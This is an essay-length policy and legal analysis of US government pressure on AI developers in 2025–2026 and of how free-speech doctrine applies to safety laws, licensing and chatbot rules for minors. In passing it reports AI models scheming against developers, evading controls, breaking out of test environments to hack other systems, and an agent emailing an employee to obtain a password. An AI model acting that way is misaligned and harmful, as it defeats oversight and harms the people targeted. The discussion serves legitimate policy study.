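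Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including some of its own older ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but others could repeat the test, and it is better evidence than a general warning about weapons.

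The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein considered it plausible at first sight. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never controlled an AI model in this way and had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries to restrict foreigners from every country.

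A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress exempted from certain economic sanctions to protect the flow of ideas. The customer's argument about remote access is stronger, because that exemption is in a sanctions law and the department used an export law.

The department lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An older model answers the requests the filter blocks. The company also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work with its testers and significant computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls, according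 to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The request did not concern political opinions, and Congress could probably pass a law restricting help with cyberattacks. But Anthropic could not refuse safely and had no settled procedure for disputing the evidence. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order, which made it easier to suspect that the earlier quarrel over military use had played a part. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair, transparent process set by statute. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that favors AI safety rules, also told CNN that the government may recall dangerous models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

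### OpenAI accepts one

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called it the government's first such request before a launch. Neither office can fine or license an AI developer, but OpenAI and the administration considered the model about as capable as Mythos, so a similar order was a realistic prospect.

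Altman told staff that a limited release was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI was due to release it widely on July 9, about two weeks after the preview began. On July 8, a White House official denied having cleared the release, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

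That statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier remark that the government was approving access customer by customer. If the White House had told OpenAI the same thing in writing when it made the request, that would have been good evidence that the company could refuse. Because the statement came after OpenAI had complied, it is much weaker evidence.

Developers also delay models for their own reasons. OpenAI postponed one in September because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could grow, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The public explanations suggest that the companies made these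 decisions themselves, but outsiders can't tell a delay that a company chose from one that an official quietly requested.

### The charge that safety work was censorship

In December 2024, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The report objected to officials urging developers to reduce bias and misinformation, to federal grants for tools that detect misinformation, and to cooperation with foreign regulators. It recommended keeping the government out of private decisions about bias or misinformation in algorithms and training data.

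The usual reply is that governments have always written voluntary standards and paid for research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023 but cannot fine a developer for ignoring it. An agency that funds a study of how false claims spread does not remove those claims, and under *Rust v. Sullivan* the government may choose which research to pay for. The July 2023 commitments did not ask any company to suppress an opinion.

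Democrats on the committee also accused Republicans of inconsistency. At a later hearing, Representative Jamie Raskin entered news articles about Republican requests to social media companies into the House Judiciary Committee's record, including a 2020 report that the first Trump administration had told Facebook to remove posts about tearing down statues. The articles show that Republicans have made such requests too, but they do not rebut the charge about AI.

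The report's concern about bias and misinformation is reasonable, because officials who define either term can count their opponents' views as errors. A developer that receives both friendly advice about "harmful bias" and a demand for records might well change how its model handles politics. But the majority needed to show a threat, and a voluntary framework isn't a threat. The same standard protects the Trump administration, which told NIST in its July 2025 AI plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Both the original wording and its deletion are better understood as the government deciding what its own advice says, which developers may ignore, than as censorship.

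### What makes a safety request defensible

A safety request is easiest to defend if officials make it openly, can point to a law that would let them act, do not target a viewpoint, and let the company refuse without penalty. Courts have not adopted this list as a test, but each item bears on the doctrines that might limit the request. Openness lets voters and judges see what happened. Legal authority suggests that officials are not using an informal request to get what they could not order. Viewpoint neutrality rules out the worst kind of censorship, and a company that can refuse without penalty is being persuaded rather than coerced.

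| | Open | Legal power | Neutral on viewpoint | Free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Yes | None needed for a promise | Mostly, though "bias" is open to abuse | Apparently |
| August 2025 letter on children | Yes | Consumer protection law | Yes | Only at the risk of a lawsuit |
| Request to Anthropic | No | Export control, disputed | Yes, on its face | No |
| Request to OpenAI | Only after a leak | None named | Yes | Doubtful |

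Two of these conditions seem to conflict, because a request from an official who can sue over a harm is never completely optional. Separating the harm from the remedy resolves this. An attorney general may insist that a company obey laws that protect children from harm, and sue if it doesn't. But the company should be free to reject the filter or crisis protocol that the attorney general prefers, since its engineers may have a better one. Any penalty should be imposed under the law the company allegedly broke, after a judge has heard both sides, and not through an unrelated contract or license.

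Officials can usually disclose that they made a request, which company received it and what legal power they relied on, without publishing the flaw that worries them.

The attorney general could rewrite the letter about suicide to meet all four conditions. The new version would be public, cite the statute, ask only about detailed methods given to apparent minors, and state that the company may choose how to solve the problem. It would also state that the office will sue only if it finds a violation. Rewriting could not fix the letter about the ranking, because the demand itself is the problem.

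## Safety rules written into law

A developer could challenge even a narrow law against giving children suicide methods by citing the same cases that protect the chatbot's answer about the flood. If courts protect model answers strongly enough to stop the governor, legislators will also need stronger justifications for safety rules. How strong depends on whether a law makes developers publish information, limits what their models tell certain users, or keeps a model off the market until officials approve it.

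### Making developers publish information

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that force a company to speak, but they are more lenient when a law requires it to disclose facts that help customers. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he did not mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the ruling, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

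The Court refused to extend this leniency in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Five of the nine justices found the notice probably unconstitutional because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial topic.

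The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the decision that matters most for AI. California had required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, among other things. The judges held that these reports were not commercial speech, because the companies had to give their opinions on contested subjects. They applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirement would probably not survive it. California later settled and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

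California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to state officials. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states define a catastrophic risk by the deaths, serious injuries or property damage that a single incident could cause. Both also count a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident.

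The duty to report incidents is probably safe. Governments have long required factual reports of industrial accidents and disease outbreaks, and few people think such reports express the sender's views.

The framework is easier to challenge because a developer must explain how it assesses a danger that some people think is imaginary. An early draft of a federal order called the idea that AI might pose catastrophic risks a "purely speculative suspicion." A developer that agreed could argue that California was making it take part in a debate, much as the state had made X define hate speech.

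SB 53 should still survive. A company can comply by describing what it does with its own product, without having to say that the risk is real. The burden is also light. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that every frontier developer already writes and publishes safety protocols of this kind. If a court treated the framework like X's reports, the state would have to show that it could not get the same information less intrusively, perhaps by testing models itself.

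If Missouri required developers to publish how their models prevent "bias against the president" and to follow what they publish, the law would resemble SB 53 in form. But it would fail for the same reason as the social media reports, because a company can't describe its approach to that subject without taking a political position. It would also let the attorney general sue over any ranking that seemed to depart from the company's published approach. Courts following the compelled-disclosure cases would therefore block a political transparency law but probably allow a safety one. A law on "harmful bias" would be harder to classify, since it could cover both an error in a hiring tool and an unwelcome opinion.

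### The first ruling on an AI transparency law

The only ruling so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, is separate from the social media case that another of Musk's companies brought against the same attorney general.

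xAI argued that this forced it to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but thinks the case is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional. A plaintiff who fails at this stage can still win later.

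xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the main dispute is whether the lenient *Zauderer* test applies. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that it should apply to laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. An outside brief filed in July in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something. Both arguments are reasonable for AB 2013, because most of its topics are plain facts, such as whether a dataset contains copyrighted works or personal information. Nobody has to give an opinion on whether using those works was fair.

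If the Ninth Circuit agrees, SB 53 will be easier to defend, though the two laws raise somewhat different problems. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which weakens the objection xAI emphasizes most, but it requires companies to disclose more about their judgment than AB 2013 does. A ruling would also matter outside California. In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Ziosi and colleagues expect California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

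### Limits on what chatbots tell children

California also regulates companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. SB 243 requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. For users of every age, operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

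Congress is considering similar rules. In June 2026, Senators Adam Schiff of California and John Curtis of Utah introduced a bill that would require design guardrails and parental settings, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Schiff's office. A House subcommittee had already advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

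A court would probably judge each part of SB 243 separately. The statement that a chatbot is not human is a fact about the product, so *Zauderer* should cover it. The reminder to take a break is closer to advice than fact, but it is the same whatever the conversation is about, and a judge who applied intermediate scrutiny would probably uphold it.

States have more freedom with sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed a state to punish the sale to minors of sexual magazines that adults could lawfully buy. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. A duty to keep a chatbot from producing explicit images for a 13-year-old fits easily within these decisions.

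The suicide provision is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. It is much broader than a ban on detailed descriptions of methods, since "suicide content" could include a novel's ending or an adult's questions about assisted dying. California's best defense, which a court could accept, is that the law requires a protocol, such as a referral to a crisis line, and does not punish every mention of suicide.

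Broader wording would make these problems worse. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept from children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or several other kinds of behavior. No developer could promise that a language model is incapable of producing an undesirable sentence, and Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots.

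Rules for minors also require companies to know which users are minors. The Supreme Court upheld age checks in *Paxton* because Texas required them on websites where much of the material was obscene for children. Most of what a general chatbot writes is suitable for a teenager, so a mandatory age check would make adults identify themselves before asking about taxes or politics. A federal judge in Arkansas applied strict scrutiny and struck down a social media age-check law in 2025. A law confined to companion chatbots is legally safer than one covering every chatbot.

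The same precedents would defeat a political version of these laws. A legislature might claim that chatbots were teaching children contempt for public officials and order developers to prevent it. The decision on violent video games rules out such an order, which would also discriminate by viewpoint.

### Approval before release

Licensing laws stop a model before the public has used it, and American courts are especially hostile to orders that forbid speech in advance, known as prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found such a danger and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.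 The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Mark and Scher think a system for classifying AI research would meet the same objection. The government knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in September 2025 they saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. The evidence has since become stronger, at least for hacking. While promoting a bill in November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs of California cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This evidence still would not justify keeping a research paper secret unless the paper itself created the danger.

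They expect a license to release a model to fare better, because courts tolerate some licensing systems if the official in charge has limited power. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, though they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the censors could delay a film for a long time and leave its owner to go to court. From this line of cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards:

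- clear standards for granting or refusing a license;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a judge;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

They add that these safeguards are unnecessary if a licensing system is content-neutral. This slightly overstates the law. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies, the Court excused a content-neutral system from Freedman's procedures but still required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow a judge to review their decisions.

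### Whether a dangerous capability is speech

Mark and Scher argue mainly that safety tests examine what a model can do, such as seeking power, scheming against its developer or helping with a cyberattack. They contrast these tests with DeepSeek's R1 model, which changes the subject when a user criticizes the Chinese Communist Party. In their view, a rule that keeps a model from helping to build a bioweapon is more like a ban on conduct. They also cite rulings that upheld restrictions on programs for making untraceable guns and on software that simulates nuclear reactors.

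The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also supports safety rules. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut out of the American market. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld it because of the data the app collected about Americans. If the government can remove an app full of protected speech for a reason unrelated to what people say on it, it can probably hold back a model that can break into hospital networks.

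The argument is weaker when the danger comes from information that a person reads. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a law against helping terrorist groups regulated conduct. The justices rejected that argument for people who wanted to teach those groups about international law and peaceful negotiation, because that help consisted of communicating. They still upheld the law, without requiring proof of a particular attack. A court would likewise treat a ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent as a restriction on speech, and would probably uphold it if it covered only detailed help that was hard to find elsewhere. Mark and Scher similarly accept that a court may well apply strict scrutiny to a law restricting bioweapon instructions, and they note that a narrowly tailored law need not be perfectly tailored.

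Mark and Scher also take seriously the objection that safety requirements change more about a model than its dangerous capability. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and other work suggests that safety training can worsen political bias. A developer that removes a hacking skill might therefore accidentally shift the model's politics. Mark and Scher reply that the purpose is to prevent misuse and that a better understanding of models could reduce the side effects. Their point about purpose is a good legal answer, since courts often accept incidental burdens on speech, but they can only hope that better understanding will reduce the side effects.

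Which tests a regulator chooses matters more than this objection. Refusing a license because a model is too persuasive about elections plainly involves opinions, while refusing one because a model can take over a network unaided does not, even if both tests appear in the same safety manual.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress now have three proposals that would test these principles. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). An earlier Senate bill would have given this work to the Energy Department and kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Its program would have examined training data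 as well as model weights, so officials might have been tempted to object to a developer's choice of sources.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. The act is the closest of the three to the system in *Freedman*. A model would stay off the market while officials decide, so a delay would have the same effect as a refusal. To be legally secure, the law would need a short deadline, permission for the developer to release the model if the deadline passes, and quick access to a judge.

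Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Jacobs are working on the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone deploys them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A power to block releases is easier to defend than a requirement that companies get approval, because the government has to act and give a reason to stop a release.

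The secretary's discretion could be a problem, because if "unacceptably dangerous" had no further definition, a court might find that the secretary could refuse a model for almost any reason. An emergency power limited to a "serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs described it, is much closer to what Justice Stewart had in mind in 1971, and courts would view it more favorably. The sponsors also promise due process. Hashim and colleagues regret that most of the measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency power would apply almost at once.

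The draft would also let the regulator make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing models, and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power is probably not comparable to the special tax on newspapers' paper and ink that the Supreme Court struck down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), though a developer could argue that it is. The justices distrusted the tax because the state had singled out the press for no reason connected with the press, whereas Congress would have a specific reason to single out very capable models.

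Safety standards could do more harm than the limits on growth if a future administration used them for political purposes. An official who considers left-leaning answers a defect could add a neutrality test to the license and call it a safety requirement. Such a term in a purchase contract mainly affects the government's own copy, but a license condition would control the version everyone uses. Congress could prevent this by listing the dangers the standards may cover, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking, and by forbidding the regulator to consider viewpoint.

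Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to test models, so it raises smaller speech problems, apart from the power to block a release.

A licensing law would at least give a developer something to appeal. The June 2026 request to OpenAI had no deadline or published standard, and no judge oversaw it. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court condemned the Rhode Island commission partly because its notices were a system of prior restraints with no judicial supervision. The Court said systems of prior restraint bear a "heavy presumption" against their validity. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which could leave developers better protected than they are now.

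A statute can also protect developers too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Any law that defines a power also limits it, so safeguards for developers will take away some of the government's flexibility. But the legal basis of the June order against Anthropic was so uncertain that the government's current flexibility is a poor standard for judging a bill.

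### The December 2025 order against state laws

States acted before Congress, and President Trump tried to stop them. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order favoring a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It directed federal officials to sue states, list "onerous" AI laws, withhold money from states that have them, and look for other grounds on which federal rules might override state laws. The order could not cancel those laws itself, because a president cannot do that alone.

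The order's speech argument concerns laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs". Its main example is Colorado's 2024 law, which requires developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Trump's theory is that a company can avoid unequal results only by making its model give false outputs. The order told the FTC to explain when such a state law conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

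Trump's claim is strongest in a case like that of a bank whose model predicts that applicants from one group will repay their loans less often. If the bank changed the predictions to even out approvals, they might become less accurate. But Bullock, who works at the legal research group LawAI, notes that Colorado forbids only *unlawful* discrimination, so its law could require a false output only where another valid law already did. He adds that an inaccurate output does not deceive anyone who knows how the company produced it, and that the Colorado law requires extensive disclosure. He knows of no case in which the FTC has used its deception rule to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

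He makes a convincing case despite calling the Colorado law "pretty bad". The First Amendment may provide a better objection. If a state made a chatbot change what it tells readers about a disputed subject, the developer could call that compelled speech without the FTC's help. xAI sued to block Colorado's law on constitutional grounds in April 2026, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). However, a lending score that a computer uses to reject an application looks more like the trading signals in *Vartuli* than like an opinion.

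The FTC theory would also let federal officials decide which outputs are truthful. If the FTC could treat a state's anti-discrimination rule as deception, it could treat a developer's own values the same way, as its proposed statement on ideological distortion suggests.

Bullock finds weaknesses in the order's other methods as well:

- The Justice Department was to argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court said that such laws are generally valid unless they deliberately favor local businesses. The older case that challengers prefer struck down an Arizona rule about packing cantaloupes and specifically distinguished safety laws.
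- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard that would replace state ones, but its statute covers telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service.
- The Commerce Department was to withhold money from a $42.45 billion broadband program. Congress set the formula for that money and said nothing about AI laws. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt to attach immigration conditions to transport grants. But the broadband statute lets courts overturn the department's decisions only in cases of corruption, fraud or misconduct, so states might find it harder to win.

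Bullock thinks the threat to withhold money is the part most likely to affect state laws, even if it is illegal. A state that fears losing broadband funds for years might drop a bill without going to court, and he expects Republican states to be the most cautious. The method is much like jawboning, but it targets legislators instead of a company. States have no First Amendment claim against it, so they would have to rely on the limits of each grant program and on the constitutional rule that Congress may not use money to coerce them.

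The final order was milder than the draft leaked in November. Trump removed an attack on SB 53 and barred his advisers from proposing that Congress override state child safety laws. Bullock points out that the child safety exception does not restrict the lawsuits or the funding cuts.

Congress has since moved away from overriding state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have replaced state law in three areas, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state protections. Maloy said the SAFE AI Act lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

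### Broad protection, narrow protection and the positions between

Developers can't easily ask for strong protection against the governor and weak protection against everyone else. If courts fully protect model answers, xAI can cite the same cases against California and Colorado that another company would cite against a political demand. If courts decide that the answers are not speech, legislators can easily pass safety rules but can also outlaw criticism of themselves. The four rules in the table show how the main positions differ. The last two rows assume that an answer someone reads has some protection, whether the right belongs to the developer or the reader.

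| Position | Ban on criticizing the governor | Ban on rating any official | Ban on nerve agent recipes | License based on hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection for all output | Fails | Fails | Survives if narrow | Probably survives with safeguards |
| No protection for output | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny for all output | Fails | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |
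| Ban on viewpoint discrimination only | Fails | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Full protection for what people read, less for what models do | Fails | Fails | Survives if narrow | Survives |

Full protection restricts safety laws less than people often assume. The recipe ban survives under every position, and courts judge factual disclosure rules by a separate, lenient test. The main drawbacks are delay and uncertainty, because a company can challenge each new rule and a legislature has to collect evidence before it acts. These drawbacks are more serious when a danger develops quickly, though an emergency power with quick court review would reduce them.

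Applying intermediate scrutiny to everything, which is close to Salib's theory, would make safety rules easier to uphold. The weakness is again pretext, because a judge might accept a ban on rating public officials if the state defended it as a neutral measure against errors.

Forbidding only viewpoint discrimination would be simple and leave more room for regulation, but it would allow every ban that treats both sides alike. Such a ban would usually suit officials who want to avoid criticism, because they don't need chatbots' praise. The chief of staff's request that the model "decline to assess officials who are still in office" was for a ban of this kind.

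The best of the middle positions is to separate what people read from what models do. It follows the old software cases, and it stops both political bans without giving developers a speech claim over a model that breaks into a network. Its one serious difficulty is that a single model often both writes text for people and takes actions. When an AI agent emails an employee to obtain a password, a person reads the email, but a state may punish it as fraud. Code that a model writes for a user is a harder case, because a programmer may study it and a computer may run it. A court would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what the code does.

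This position also gives officials an incentive to describe a model's answers as actions. A regulator could call an essay on vaccines "medical conduct" or a political summary "election interference". Courts would have to ask whether the harm occurs only because a reader believes or acts on what the model wrote. If it does, the rule restricts speech and needs the stronger justification, no matter how dangerous the subject is.
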